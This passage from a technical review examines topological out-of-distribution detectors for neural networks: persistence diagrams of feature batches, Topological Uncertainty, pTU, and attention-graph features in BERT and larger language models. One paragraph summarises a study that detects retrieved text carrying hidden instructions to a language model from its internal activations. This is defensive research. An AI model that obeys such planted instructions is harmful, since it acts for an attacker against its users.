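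The four corners of a unit square give an example of a loop. The sides appear at r = 1 and form the loop. The diagonals appear at r = √2 ≈ 1.41 and fill it in, so the loop's lifetime is about 0.41. A persistence diagram plots each component or loop by the scales at which it appears and disappears. By convention, long lifetimes indicate real structure and short ones indicate noise.

Some papers instead grow a ball of radius r around each point and join two points when their balls touch. This halves every value, as *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) notes, so lifetimes from different papers may not be comparable.

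### Different batches with the same diagram

The batches {0, 1, 2} and {20, 21, 22} both have finite H0 lifetimes of {1, 1}, while {0, 3, 6} has {3, 3}. If the in-distribution features were {0, 1, 2}, a detector based on these lifetimes would flag the nearby batch {0, 3, 6} and accept the distant batch {20, 21, 22}.

Likewise, in any number of dimensions, shifting, rotating or reflecting a batch leaves its internal distances, and therefore its diagram, unchanged. Suppose we draw four batches of outliers in the running example, one from a Gaussian with unit covariance centred on each of P, Q, R and S. Their diagrams all follow the same distribution, although the batch around P is far from all the data and the one around S coincides with a known class. A detector that flags long lifetimes would accept all four. A typical ID batch of the same size would have a mean H0 lifetime roughly 40% longer,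 because its points are spread over two clusters instead of one.

Batches with different internal distances can also share a diagram. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a right angle but have the same diagram as three points spaced 1 apart on a straight line. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) studies families of point sets that share a diagram.

### Joining the batch to a reference set

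A detector can recover information about position by computing the diagram of the batch together with a reference set of ID features. The union of {0, 1, 2} and {20, 21, 22} has finite H0 lifetimes of {1, 1, 1, 1, 18}, where 18 is the gap between the two sets.

*The Density of Cross-Persistence Diagrams and Its Applications* (Mironenko, Burnaev and Barannikov, 2026) uses a refinement called a cross-barcode, which sets all distances within one of the two sets to zero, so the remaining lifetimes describe the other set and its relation to the first. If we do this to the reference set {0, 1, 2}, the batch {20, 21, 22} has nonzero H0 lifetimes of {1, 1, 18}, a total of 20. The batch {0.5, 1.5, 2.5}, which lies among the reference points, has a total of 1.5. For an isolated outlier, the added lifetime is its nearest-neighbour distance.

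Mironenko and colleagues used total lifetimes to test whether a sample of images came from a given class or another. For handwritten digits in MNIST, the totals for the two cases barely overlapped. They overlapped noticeably for about 40% of the pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and COIL-20 (photographs of 20 objects), and the task was even harder on CIFAR-100. Adding noise to one of the two sets improved the separation, and on COIL-20 a wide range of noise levels brought the average overlap close to zero.

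### How trained networks simplify their classes

The case for using topology without a reference set depends on a finding about how trained networks change the shape of each class. *Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) counted the components, loops and enclosed cavities in each class through the layers of two-class networks. In one artificial dataset, a class consisted of nine separate disks, which had usually merged into a single component by the last layer of a well-trained network.

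They found the same trend in handwritten zeros. At the smallest scale they examined, the total number of components, loops and cavities fell from 525 in the input to 1 by the sixth layer of a ReLU network. A network using the smooth tanh function still had 9 at its tenth and last layer. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so it can send many different inputs to the same point. Tanh is one-to-one and can merge points only through rounding.

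These counts don't depend on how far apart the features are. Naitzat and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the smallest number of links between them, regardless of how long the links are. They chose this measure because layers stretch and shrink different regions by very different amounts.

### Mean lifetimes in CIFAR and MNIST networks

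In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks simplify outliers in the same way. They trained one ResNet-18 on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then computed persistent homology on the 512-dimensional features. For each dataset, they drew 50,000 random batches of 25 to 150 inputs, with replacement. The 95% intervals for mean H0 lifetime in batches of 150 were as follows.

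| Training dataset | Training images | Test images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000–1.118 | 0.996–1.113 | 1.303–1.460 (EMNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.452–1.586 | 1.529–1.719 | 2.272–2.460 (CIFAR-100) |

The intervals for outliers lie well above those for ID images, so a threshold on mean H0 lifetime would separate nearly all of these batches. CIFAR-100 is a useful test because it is near-OOD for CIFAR-10. But every batch was either entirely ID or entirely OOD, and each comparison used a single trained network.

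The MNIST result is harder to interpret because EMNIST contains handwritten digits as well as letters, and Datta and colleagues do not specify which classes they used. If they included digits, some of the supposed outliers belonged to known classes, and part of the gap may come from differences in how the images were prepared.

Other summaries separated the batches less well. The intervals for maximum H0 lifetime overlapped, and on MNIST the maximum was typically longer for training images than for outliers. Loop lifetimes also overlapped and were short on average for every dataset. Datta and colleagues take this as a sign that the network could still simplify CIFAR-100 to some extent.

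### Topology or spacing

Mean H0 lifetime is the average edge length of the batch's minimum spanning tree, which connects all the points using the smallest possible total edge length. The tree can be built by going through the pairs of points from closest to farthest and adding an edge whenever it joins two separate components. Each added edge's length therefore equals the lifetime of the component that disappears. *A fractal dimension for measures via persistent homology* (2018) describes this equality as well known.

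The mean H0 lifetime is thus the mean edge length of the tree. It depends on batch size because a larger sample from the same distribution usually has shorter edges. A threshold set for batches of 150 therefore won't suit batches of 25.

It also depends on scale. Doubling every feature vector doubles every lifetime without adding or removing any components or loops. The midpoint of the interval for CIFAR-100 is about 46% higher than for CIFAR-10 test images. Enlarging the same arrangement of points by 46% would produce this difference.

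The other summaries also suggest that spacing explains much of the result. Maximum H0 lifetime measures the widest gap between components, and H1 measures loops. A difference in either would be more direct evidence of a different overall shape, but neither separated the batches. Datta's results therefore show that the outliers' features are farther apart, which is useful for detection, but they are weak evidence that the features' topology is more complicated. Repeating the experiment with the link-counting distance used by Naitzat and colleagues would help distinguish the two explanations.

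*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses total H0 and H1 lifetimes to study how well networks perform on shifted data. It describes them as a purely topological measure that ignores exact distances, but total H0 lifetime is a sum of distances.

### Comparisons with cheaper statistics

If persistence mostly measures spacing, simpler statistics may work just as well. Kaleche (2026) tested this in *How fine a change can moments see?* on batches of 200 text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of passages. He made the embeddings in some batches less diverse, then adjusted them to keep their mean and covariance exactly the same. The table shows how many altered batches each statistic detected while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones.

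| Statistic | Altered batches caught | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| First persistence landscape | 0% | 4.64 ms |
| Total persistence | 75% | 4.64 ms |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 64% | 0.46 ms |
| Kurtosis | 100% | 0.04 ms |
| Kernel test with matched bandwidth | 100% | 1.01 ms |

Total persistence is the sum of the lifetimes in the persistence diagram, and the first landscape is a curve that traces the diagram's most prominent structures. Both come from the same diagram, so the choice of summary alone explains why one detector was useless and the other fairly good. Kurtosis, here the average fourth power of Mahalanobis distance, did better than either with less than a hundredth of the computation.

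The kernel test compares two sets using a similarity measure that decreases with distance, at a rate set by its bandwidth. The test needs a suitable bandwidth, since a common default gave an AUROC of only 0.60, but it was the most robust method. When Kaleche optimised the altered batches to match normal ones in mean, covariance, neighbour distances and kurtosis, AUROC fell to about 0.6 for both kurtosis and the persistence landscape but stayed at 1.00 for the kernel test.

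Persistent homology can still detect differences that these simpler statistics miss. Kaleche constructs a ring and a filled disk with the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments, so kurtosis cannot distinguish them. The longest loop lifetime was 0.455 for the ring and 0.118 for the disk. It is less clear that real features contain such rings. In one set of 384-dimensional text embeddings, loops were indistinguishable from those in Gaussian noise with the same covariance until Kaleche reduced the number of dimensions. High dimensionality may also explain why loops were uninformative in Datta's 512-dimensional features.

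Lifetimes also omit the scale at which a feature appears. A loop that appears at 1 and disappears at 1.41 has the same lifetime as one that appears at 2 and disappears at 2.41. In simulations, *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) shifted the scales at which loops appear and disappear by the same amount. A test based on lifetimes then flagged a difference in 5.2% of cases, which was its false-alarm rate. Such shifts can't affect H0, where every component appears at zero.

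Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied language-model prompts in which retrieved text contained hidden instructions. They computed persistent homology on batches of 4,096 internal activation vectors from Mistral 7B and trained a classifier on the resulting summaries. The classifier perfectly separated normal from manipulated batches in the layers they report. Mean H0 lifetime was the most important summary in every layer and was longer for manipulated prompts, as it was for Datta's outliers.

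However, a linear classifier reached at least 99.5% accuracy in the same layers on individual activation vectors, a harder task than classifying thousands together. Both methods also trained on labelled examples of the manipulation, which a detector of unknown outliers would not have. Fay and colleagues present persistent homology mainly as a way to describe how the activations change, and their results support that use better than the claim that detection needs topology.

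### Outliers that form a simple diagram

Datta and colleagues base their test on the claim that a trained network maps ID inputs of one class to a single component without holes. If this always holds, a batch from one class that forms a more complicated shape cannot be ID. For a batch from several classes, they expect one component per class.

But the claim does not imply that a batch with a simple shape must be ID, because a network can simplify outliers too. ReLU can merge unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, and the nine disks in Naitzat's experiment show that a network can merge inputs that started far apart.

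The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment whose features overlapped with those of cats are a likely example. A batch of them could have much the same diagram as a batch of cats. Joining the batch to a reference set would not help, because the dogs' features lie among the reference points. In the running example, joining a batch centred on P to a reference set would reveal it through at least one long edge, but a batch centred on S would still go undetected.

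Outliers can also have short lifetimes without resembling any class. Single-colour images have small feature norms, so a batch of them would probably have features packed closely near the origin and a low mean lifetime. A detector that also flagged unusually short lifetimes might catch this batch, but it would raise false alarms when an ID batch happened to contain many similar images.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports that a classifier could handle some inputs from outside its training distribution as part of its normal task, but the researchers found no geometric statistic of the features that explained when it could do so.

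### A few outliers in a normal batch

Averaging over a batch can hide even an outlier with very unusual features. A batch of 150 inputs has 149 finite H0 lifetimes. If one outlier adds an edge of 10 where an ID input would have added 1.6, the mean rises by only 8.4/149 ≈ 0.06. The interval for CIFAR-10 test images is 0.19 wide, so the batch would usually still look normal.

Less extreme outliers must make up a larger share of the batch to be detected. If the mean rises in proportion to the number of CIFAR-100 images mixed into a CIFAR-10 batch, a batch whose mean starts in the middle of the ID interval would need about 19 outliers out of 150 images to reach the upper end.

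Outliers that resemble one another are harder to detect, because a compact group adds only one long edge. If 140 ID inputs are joined by edges of length 1.6, and ten outliers lie 10 units away from them but only 0.5 from one another, the tree has 139 edges of 1.6, one of 10 and nine of 0.5. The mean edge length is 1.59, slightly lower than the 1.6 of a batch without outliers.

Maximum lifetime avoids this averaging, since a single edge of 10 determines it if all the others are shorter. But ID batches also contain occasional long edges, which is probably why the maximum separated Datta's datasets poorly. Smaller batches reduce the dilution but make the mean more variable. A batch of one has no finite lifetimes, so its diagram contains no information about the input. Some detectors, such as the one in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025),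 apply persistent homology to the network itself instead of a cloud of features.

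## Topological summaries of a single input

A network computes thousands of intermediate values for a single input. A detector can arrange these values as a weighted graph and compute the graph's persistence diagram. Activation graphs connect neurons in neighbouring layers of a classifier, and attention graphs connect the words of a text inside a language model.

### Topological Uncertainty

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, introduced a score of the same name (TU). It measures whether an input activates a trained classifier in the way training inputs of the same predicted class did:

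1. For each pair of neighbouring layers, draw an edge from every neuron i in the first layer to every neuron j in the next. Its weight is |W(i,j)·x(i)|, where x(i) is the activation of neuron i for this input and W(i,j) is the network's own weight.
2. Go through the edges from heaviest to lightest and keep each one that joins two separate components. The kept edges form a maximum spanning tree, which connects all the neurons with the largest possible total weight.
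3. Sort the tree's weights. As with the minimum spanning tree of a batch, the sorted list is the persistence diagram for connected components.
4. Compare the list with the mean diagram of the predicted class. This mean diagram contains the average largest weight over the class's training inputs, the average second-largest weight, and so on.
5. Average the distances over the layers. A high average indicates an outlier.

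For a tree with N edges, the distance in step 4 is

Dist² = (1/N) · Σ_i (w_i − w̄_i)²

where w_i is the input's i-th largest weight and w̄_i is the class average. Sorting makes the comparison cheap, since the best way to match two lists of numbers is by rank. Most of the cost comes from building the graph. For a layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs, this took up to 0.9 seconds on a laptop processor, and extracting the tree took about 0.03 seconds.

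### What the sorted weights leave out

A layer of that size has 401,408 edges, and the tree keeps only 1,295 of them. Sorting then removes the information about which neurons those edges connect.

Suppose neuron 1 has outgoing weights (1, 2) and neuron 2 has outgoing weights (2, 1). With activations (3, 1), the edges weigh 3 and 6 from neuron 1, and 2 and 1 from neuron 2. The tree keeps 6, 3 and 2. With activations (1, 3), the edges weigh 1 and 2 from neuron 1, and 6 and 3 from neuron 2, so the tree again keeps 6, 3 and 2. The two inputs therefore have identical diagrams, even though the outputs are (5, 7) for the first and (7, 5) for the second, and a different output is larger in each.

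TU compares each input with the mean of its predicted class, which can restore some of this information if the classes have different mean diagrams. This doesn't help TU separate an outlier from training inputs that have the same tree weights and the same predicted class. For example, if two neurons both have outgoing weights (1, 2), the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give outputs of (4, 8) and tree weights of {6, 3, 2}. If all the training inputs of that class have activations close to (3, 1), a distance score on the activations would flag (1, 3), but TU would not.

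In the running example, the logits are (−3x₁, 3x₁). Both edges from the horizontal coordinate have weight 3|x₁|, and the edges from the vertical coordinate have weight 0. Both classes have a mean diagram of about {9, 9, 0}, and a threshold of 4.8 accepts 95% of ID inputs.

| Point | Tree weights | TU | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (12, 0) | {36, 36, 0} | 22.0 | Flag |
| Q (0, 0) | {0, 0, 0} | 7.3 | Flag |
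| R (3, 4) | {9, 9, 0} | 0 | Accept |
| S (3, 0) | {9, 9, 0} | 0 | Accept |

TU flags unusually strong connections as well as unusually weak ones, so it catches P, which every logit score missed. *Topological Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection in the Neural-network EoS Inference* (2025), which applies TU to networks that analyse neutron star data, describes it as complementary to softmax confidence, ODIN and energy. P is an example, but R and S get past TU as well.

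Whether TU misses R depends partly on the weights that training happens to produce. The same large weight from the vertical coordinate to each logit would shift both logits equally, leaving every prediction unchanged. But it would also give R unusually heavy edges, which TU could detect.

In a deeper network, TU could in principle detect an outlier like S if it included the early layers, which may respond differently to an unseen class even if the final features do not. But Lacombe and colleagues computed TU on only the last two layers of their networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

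### Early results against a weak baseline

Lacombe and colleagues compared TU with softmax confidence on a small CIFAR-10 network from a programming tutorial. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Outliers | Softmax confidence | TU |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.583 | 0.947 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.549 | 0.864 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.272 | 0.882 |
| Uniform noise | 0.318 | 0.802 |
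| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.276 | 0.658 |
| Textures | 0.326 | 0.573 |

TU beat the confidence baseline on all six datasets, although the researchers acknowledge that TU performed poorly on textures. But the baseline was so weak that beating it means little. On four of the datasets, the baseline scored well below chance, so the network tended to assign higher confidence to outliers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Reversing the confidence score would have given AUROCs of 0.724 on SVHN and 0.674 on textures, both higher than TU's.

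Softmax confidence usually does much better than this. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues reached 0.850 on house numbers before any special training.

Some of the baseline figures also appear to be wrong. For a digit classifier tested on pictures of clothing, Lacombe and colleagues report that softmax confidence had a false positive rate of 0% at a true positive rate of 95%, but an AUROC of only 0.64. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.95, so the AUROCs in the table may understate how well softmax confidence performed.

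If the figures are roughly right, this network's activations contained information about these outliers that its confidence did not. The experiment doesn't show that a spanning tree is needed to extract that information. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, and a black pixel has an activation of zero, so every edge leaving it has zero weight. A simple sum of the activations might also have separated the digits from photographs. All six datasets are far-OOD for CIFAR-10, so the experiment didn't test near-OOD outliers.

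TU did best on graphs of molecules, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. Some of the outliers were random graphs with about the same average number of vertices and edges as the training graphs, so TU could not have relied on size alone. But the classifier received 40 numerical features of each graph, and TU was not compared with a distance score on those features.

In another test, the researchers inverted random pixels in handwritten digits. As they inverted more pixels, accuracy fell and TU rose, while softmax confidence stayed close to 1. When they blurred the digits instead, confidence fell along with accuracy, so it could also warn of the shift.

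### Comparisons with other summaries of the activations

Later experiments compared TU with methods that keep more of the activation graph. In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) first examined neural persistence, a related measure that builds the same kind of tree from the network's weights alone. They randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys any pattern in where the strong connections are.

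In layers after the first, shuffling the weights usually changed neural persistence by less than 0.02, about as much as retraining the network from a different starting point. The measure therefore depended mainly on how widely the weights varied, and their variance worked about as well for deciding when to stop training. TU's trees may also reflect the spread of edge weights more than the structure of the graph. But TU multiplies the weights by activations, and the researchers did not repeat the shuffling on activation graphs.

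They did compare TU with other methods at detecting corrupted images. Each test compared a batch of corrupted images with a batch of clean ones. These were the detection rates for batches of 100 images with added Gaussian noise:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 18.9% | 43.1% | 65.0% |
| TU | 31.3% | 16.1% | 37.2% |
| MAGDiff | 38.5% | 32.8% | 51.3% |
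| Deep graph persistence | 50.9% | 40.7% | 79.2% |

*MAGDiff* (2023) compares an input's activation graph with the mean graph of each class. It does not sort the edges, so it keeps the information about which neurons each edge connects. Across the three datasets and four kinds of corruption, it detected batches of this size more often than TU in nine of twelve cases. Sorting may discard useful information, but MAGDiff also used only the final layer here, so the difference may not be due to sorting.

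The softmax outputs also beat TU in seven of the twelve cases, so TU's advantage over the classifier's outputs in the original experiments did not carry over reliably to other networks and a different task.

Girrbach and colleagues propose deep graph persistence, which connects each input of the network directly to each output. Each connection is as strong as the best path between the two, and a path is only as strong as its weakest edge. The method builds a single tree from these connections instead of one per layer. It often did best on noise, but it was worse than the other methods at detecting rotated and zoomed images.

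It also standardises each layer's edge weights by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding this step to TU raised its detection rate on noisy MNIST digits from 37.2% to 75.1%. Deep graph persistence reached 67.7% without the step and 79.2% with it. On this test, either standardising or the more elaborate graph alone therefore gave most of the improvement that the two gave together. For images with randomly blackened pixels, standardising reduced TU's detection rate from 62.3% to 58.3%.

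All these corruptions are covariate shifts, so the tests do not measure how well the methods detect new classes.

### Predictive topological uncertainty

TU treats the network's weights as fixed. Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a Bayesian network and measure how much an input's diagrams change from one plausible set of weights to another. For a network with L layers, predictive topological uncertainty (pTU) is

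pTU(x) = (1/L) · Σ_ℓ Var_θ[D_ℓ(x, θ)]

Here D_ℓ(x, θ) is the sorted list of tree weights at layer ℓ when the network has weights θ. The variance is the average squared distance of these lists from their mean. If two sampled networks give {6, 3, 2} and {4, 3, 2}, the mean is {5, 3, 2}. Each list's squared distance from the mean is 1/3, so the variance for that layer is also 1/3. Yeh and Yang sampled 30 sets of weights for each input in their detection experiments.

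Like TU, pTU discards loops in the graph. A graph whose edges only run between two layers can contain a loop, although Yeh and Yang justify discarding loops by stating that it cannot. In the example with activations (3, 1), the four edges form a loop, and the tree leaves out the edge with a weight of 1 because it would complete that loop.

pTU can be low even for a clear outlier. An edge's weight is proportional to the activation it starts from, so doubling an input quadruples the variance in the first layer. In the running example, both activations at Q are zero, so every sampled network gives the same diagram, {0, 0, 0}, and Q has a pTU of zero. A detector that flagged only high pTU would give Q the lowest possible outlier score.

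Yeh and Yang avoid this by comparing distributions of pTU instead of setting a threshold for single inputs, so their detector needs a batch of inputs. They calculate pTU for each input in a reference set and in a new set of the same size, then measure how far apart the two distributions are. They then pool the values, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often the groups are at least as far apart as the original sets. If this happens less than 5% of the time, they conclude that the sets come from different distributions.

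The experiments used networks trained on house numbers, handwritten digits and clothing, and tested each on the other two datasets and on CIFAR-10. All nine tests on shifted data gave p-values below 0.05, and seven gave 0.001. The paper's discussion describes the test of the house-number network on CIFAR-10 as a failure, but the reported p-value of 0.026 is significant at the paper's own threshold of 0.05. The clothing network's p-value on new clothing images was 0.053, just above the threshold for a false alarm.

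These p-values are a poor guide to how well pTU would separate individual outliers, because with enough inputs, even a small difference between two largely overlapping distributions can give a very low p-value.

To measure the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real shift, they added noise to clothing images. The noise had a standard deviation of 1/3 and a mean of μ, so a larger μ made the images brighter on average. They compared images at μ = 0 with images at larger μ, 100 times for each value, and the rejection rate rose with μ. Both sets of images contained noise, so the experiment mainly measured sensitivity to brightness. pTU should detect changes in brightness easily because it depends on the size of the activations.

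Yeh and Yang also trained networks on mildly noisy images and took lower rejection rates as a sign that those networks were more robust. But making a network less sensitive to a shift also makes the shift harder to detect. This is a drawback if users want an alarm for changes that leave the correct label the same.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

Both scores come with a stability theorem, which limits how much a small change in the input can change the score. For activation graphs, Lacombe and colleagues prove the following bound for two inputs x and y:

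max_i |w_i(x) − w_i(y)| ≤ A · max_j |x_j − y_j|

The left-hand side is the largest change in any of the sorted tree weights, and the right-hand side is the largest change in any pixel multiplied by a constant A. The proof has three steps:

1. If no edge in a graph changes by more than δ, no sorted tree weight changes by more than δ. This is a standard result in topological data analysis.
2. An edge's weight changes by at most |W(i,j)| times the change in the activation of neuron i.
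3. If no input to a layer changes by more than δ, no output changes by more than A_ℓ·δ. Here A_ℓ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in layer ℓ. This holds for ReLU and other activation functions that never magnify a difference. Multiplying these constants over the layers gives A.

A small constant limits the detector's sensitivity. Suppose three layers each have a constant of 0.5, so A = 0.125. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 then changes the tree weights by at most 0.0125. If the weights vary by about 0.1 among ID inputs, the shift is practically undetectable.

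A large constant makes the bound too loose to be useful. If each layer has a constant of 10, then A = 1,000, and the same shift could change the tree weights by up to 100. Constants above 10 can easily occur, since a neuron with 784 incoming weights of average size 0.05 has a sum of about 39.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the change, so it does not guarantee that a detector will flag a shift. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) are far apart but have identical diagrams, which satisfies the bound for any constant. Lacombe and colleagues note that a low constant is not crucial for their purpose, since they want different inputs to have different scores.

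Yeh and Yang extend the theorem to distributions:

W_p(pTU(X), pTU(Y)) ≤ C · W_p(X, Y)

The Wasserstein distance W_p measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If two sets of inputs have similar distributions, their pTU values therefore also have similar distributions, up to the constant C. The researchers present this as the theoretical basis for their test, but a powerful test would need a guarantee that different input distributions produce different pTU distributions.

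The constant C can also be much larger than for TU, because a variance depends on squared weights. With three layers whose constants are all 10, no biases, a largest weight of 1 and pixel values up to 1, the final layer alone adds about 133,000 to C under the paper's formula. The proof also treats the layer constants as fixed, although they depend on weights that change from one sampled network to the next. Averaging the constants over the samples would probably fix this.

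### Attention graphs in BERT

For text, a detector can build a graph from a language model's attention weights. BERT, an early transformer model, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its attention heads gives every ordered pair of tokens a weight that determines how much the first token's new representation draws on the second. For each first token, these weights add up to 1.

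Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, used such graphs to distinguish human writing from machine-generated text. Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, adapted the approach to OOD detection. They define the distance between tokens i and j as

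d(i, j) = 1 − max(a_ij, a_ji)

where a_ij and a_ji are the attention weights in the two directions. Tokens are close together if either attends strongly to the other.

Suppose the larger attention weights between three tokens are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The distances are then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The two shortest edges join all three tokens into one component, so the component lifetimes are {0.3, 0.6}. Any other three tokens with the same distances have the same diagram, whatever they mean.

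The detector summarises each diagram by its entropy, which is highest when all the lifetimes are equal, and by two measures of how large the lifetimes are. It does this for connected components, loops and two higher-dimensional kinds of hole. This gives 12 features for each of BERT's 144 attention heads, or 1,728 features per text.

Topology supplies only the features, and the final score is either the distance to the fifth-nearest ID text or the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The comparison method uses the same distances on BERT's standard embedding, the vector for a marker that BERT places at the start of every text.

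The ID texts were headlines and abstracts of politics and entertainment articles from the news site HuffPost. The AUROCs with the nearest-neighbour distance were as follows.

| Outliers | Topology, pre-trained | Embedding, pre-trained | Topology, fine-tuned | Embedding, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.940 | 0.680 | 0.958 | 0.771 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.551 | 0.947 |
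| HuffPost business news | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.884 |

The topological method was much better than the embedding method at detecting film reviews but much worse at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles. Before fine-tuning, neither method was much better than chance on business news, which came from the same site as the in-distribution texts. Fine-tuning BERT to separate politics from entertainment greatly improved the embedding method on both kinds of news but improved the topological method little.

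### Structure, meaning or length

Pollano and colleagues explain the results as a difference between structure and meaning. The reviews that the topological method flagged most confidently had unusual structure. One was a series of fragments separated by long rows of dots, and another was a mock timeline of short notes such as "Laugh" and "Yawn". But the method also matched an article about a dust storm in Belarus with one about American food aid, which had a similar form but an unrelated subject. The embedding made the opposite mistake by matching film reviews with entertainment news about films.

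Kushnareva and colleagues found support for part of this explanation when they trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic properties from the topological features. The features retained information about sentence length and the depth of the grammatical structure, but for most tasks involving meaning, the classifiers were much less accurate than those using the attention heads directly.

However, length alone might explain much of the success on film reviews. Reviews are usually much longer than a headline and an abstract, and several of the features depend directly on the number of tokens. A text with n tokens has n − 1 finite component lifetimes, so their entropy is at most log₂(n − 1), which is 4.9 for 30 tokens and 8.2 for 300. Because each token's attention weights add up to 1, a longer text also has smaller weights on average, which moves most distances closer to 1.

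In an example from the paper, one attention head had an entropy of 3.108 for the headline "President issues vows as tensions with China rise". This is close to the maximum, which is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 if each of the eight words is one token and there is a marker at each end. At least for this head, the entropy contained little information beyond the number of tokens.

The failure on CNN and Daily Mail articles also fits this explanation, since Pollano and colleagues note that those articles resembled the ID texts in both sentence structure and length. They could have separated the two explanations by cutting the reviews to the length of the ID texts, or by using token count alone as a score.

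Attention graphs probably contain some information besides length. Kushnareva and colleagues cut all texts to at most 128 tokens, which should have made most the same length. The total component lifetime alone still distinguished human writing from text by GPT-2, an early text generator, with 82% accuracy on one dataset. But their classifier learned from labelled examples of both kinds of text, so this is weaker evidence that the same features would detect an unknown kind of outlier.

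### Attention graphs in larger language models

Recent work on larger models mostly uses attention graphs to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. This task differs from OOD detection because a model can invent an answer to a familiar kind of question or correctly answer an unfamiliar one.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) measures how strongly a response is connected to its prompt. It sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero, as a cross-barcode does with a reference set, so the remaining lifetimes describe how the response attaches to the prompt. Many of the attention heads it selects tend to copy earlier tokens. Part of the signal may therefore come from the response repeating the prompt, which could be measured more simply.

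*CodeTD* (2026) applies a similar measure to generated code. It trains a classifier on correct and incorrect code, so, like the GPT-2 detector, it learns from labelled examples of what it should catch.

*HalluZig* (2026) follows the attention graph through the model's layers. Ordinary persistent homology requires a graph that only grows, but an edge present in one layer may be missing from the next. HalluZig therefore uses zigzag persistence, a variant that allows edges to disappear and return. This retains information about the order of the layers, which TU loses when it averages over them.

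*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) represents each response as its own cloud of points. Each attention head in the last 15 layers becomes a point whose coordinates are all of that head's attention weights. A text of T tokens gives each point T² coordinates, so 100 tokens give 10,000 dimensions and 200 tokens give 40,000. Distances between the points can therefore depend on the length of the text, and comparisons between responses would need to control for length.

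## The signals compared on the same outliers

The results so far come from many different networks and datasets, so they don't show how the signals would rank on the same outliers. Several studies have compared logit and distance scores this way, but they rarely agree on which score is best. The ranking depends on the type of outlier, the features the network has learned, and what the benchmark counts as OOD.

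### Four detectors and three clusters of outliers

Kaur and colleagues trained a small classifier on two half-moon-shaped classes and tested four detectors on the same three clusters of outliers. Cluster A was far from all the training data. Cluster B lay outside both classes but within the spread of the pooled data, and cluster C lay close to the decision boundary. They set every threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and got the following results.

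| Detector | TNR | Clusters missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, pooled Gaussian | 39.09% | B and C |
| Softmax confidence | 60.91% | A |
| Reconstruction error, principal components of each class | 80.91% | C |
| Label agreement among nearest neighbours | 15% | A and B |

As the running example predicts, the pooled Gaussian accepted outliers between the classes, like Q, and softmax confidence accepted outliers far beyond one class, like P.

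Label agreement flags an input if its nearest training inputs belong to different classes. Unlike the nearest-neighbour distance, it ignores how far away those inputs are, so it misses an outlier far beyond one class if all its neighbours come from that class. In the running example, this detector would flag only Q, as softmax confidence does.

The overall TNR is less informative than the list of missed clusters, because it depends on how many outliers each cluster contains. Suppose the outliers form three clusters, with 100 in A, 100 in B and 20 in C. A detector that misses only A has a TNR of 55%, and one that misses only C has a TNR of 91%. If A had 20 outliers and C had 100, the two TNRs would be swapped, even though each detector would still miss the same cluster.

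The clusters represent only the first three of the five types of outlier that Kaur and colleagues describe. None of the four detectors uses persistent homology, although the paper lists topology among the signatures that detectors rely on.

### The same comparison on photographs

On real images, the pattern is harder to see. Kaur and colleagues also compared softmax confidence, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on networks trained on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-50, their respective TNRs were 42.1%, 79.5% and 94.3% on Tiny ImageNet, and 44.7%, 63.6% and 72.9% on SVHN. Mahalanobis distance did best and softmax confidence did worst in all five combinations of network and outlier dataset.

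This version of Mahalanobis distance had advantages over the one in the half-moon test. It combined several layers and shifted each image's pixels, with settings tuned on adversarial images (ID images altered to fool the classifier). Softmax confidence had no settings to tune.

A detector that clearly leads on a whole dataset can still miss certain kinds of outliers. In the test with pictures of sea, road, bees and butterflies, the Mahalanobis detector missed all four images that Kaur and colleagues show as examples. They chose these images to illustrate the problem, so the images don't show how common such misses are.

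The choice of measure can also change how the detectors rank. On SVHN, Mahalanobis distance had a higher TNR than ODIN but a lower AUROC (0.915 against 0.935). The paper gives softmax confidence the highest AUROC of the three, 0.973, but this figure and its TNR can't both be correct. If 55.3% of outliers pass at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, AUROC can be at most 0.972.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

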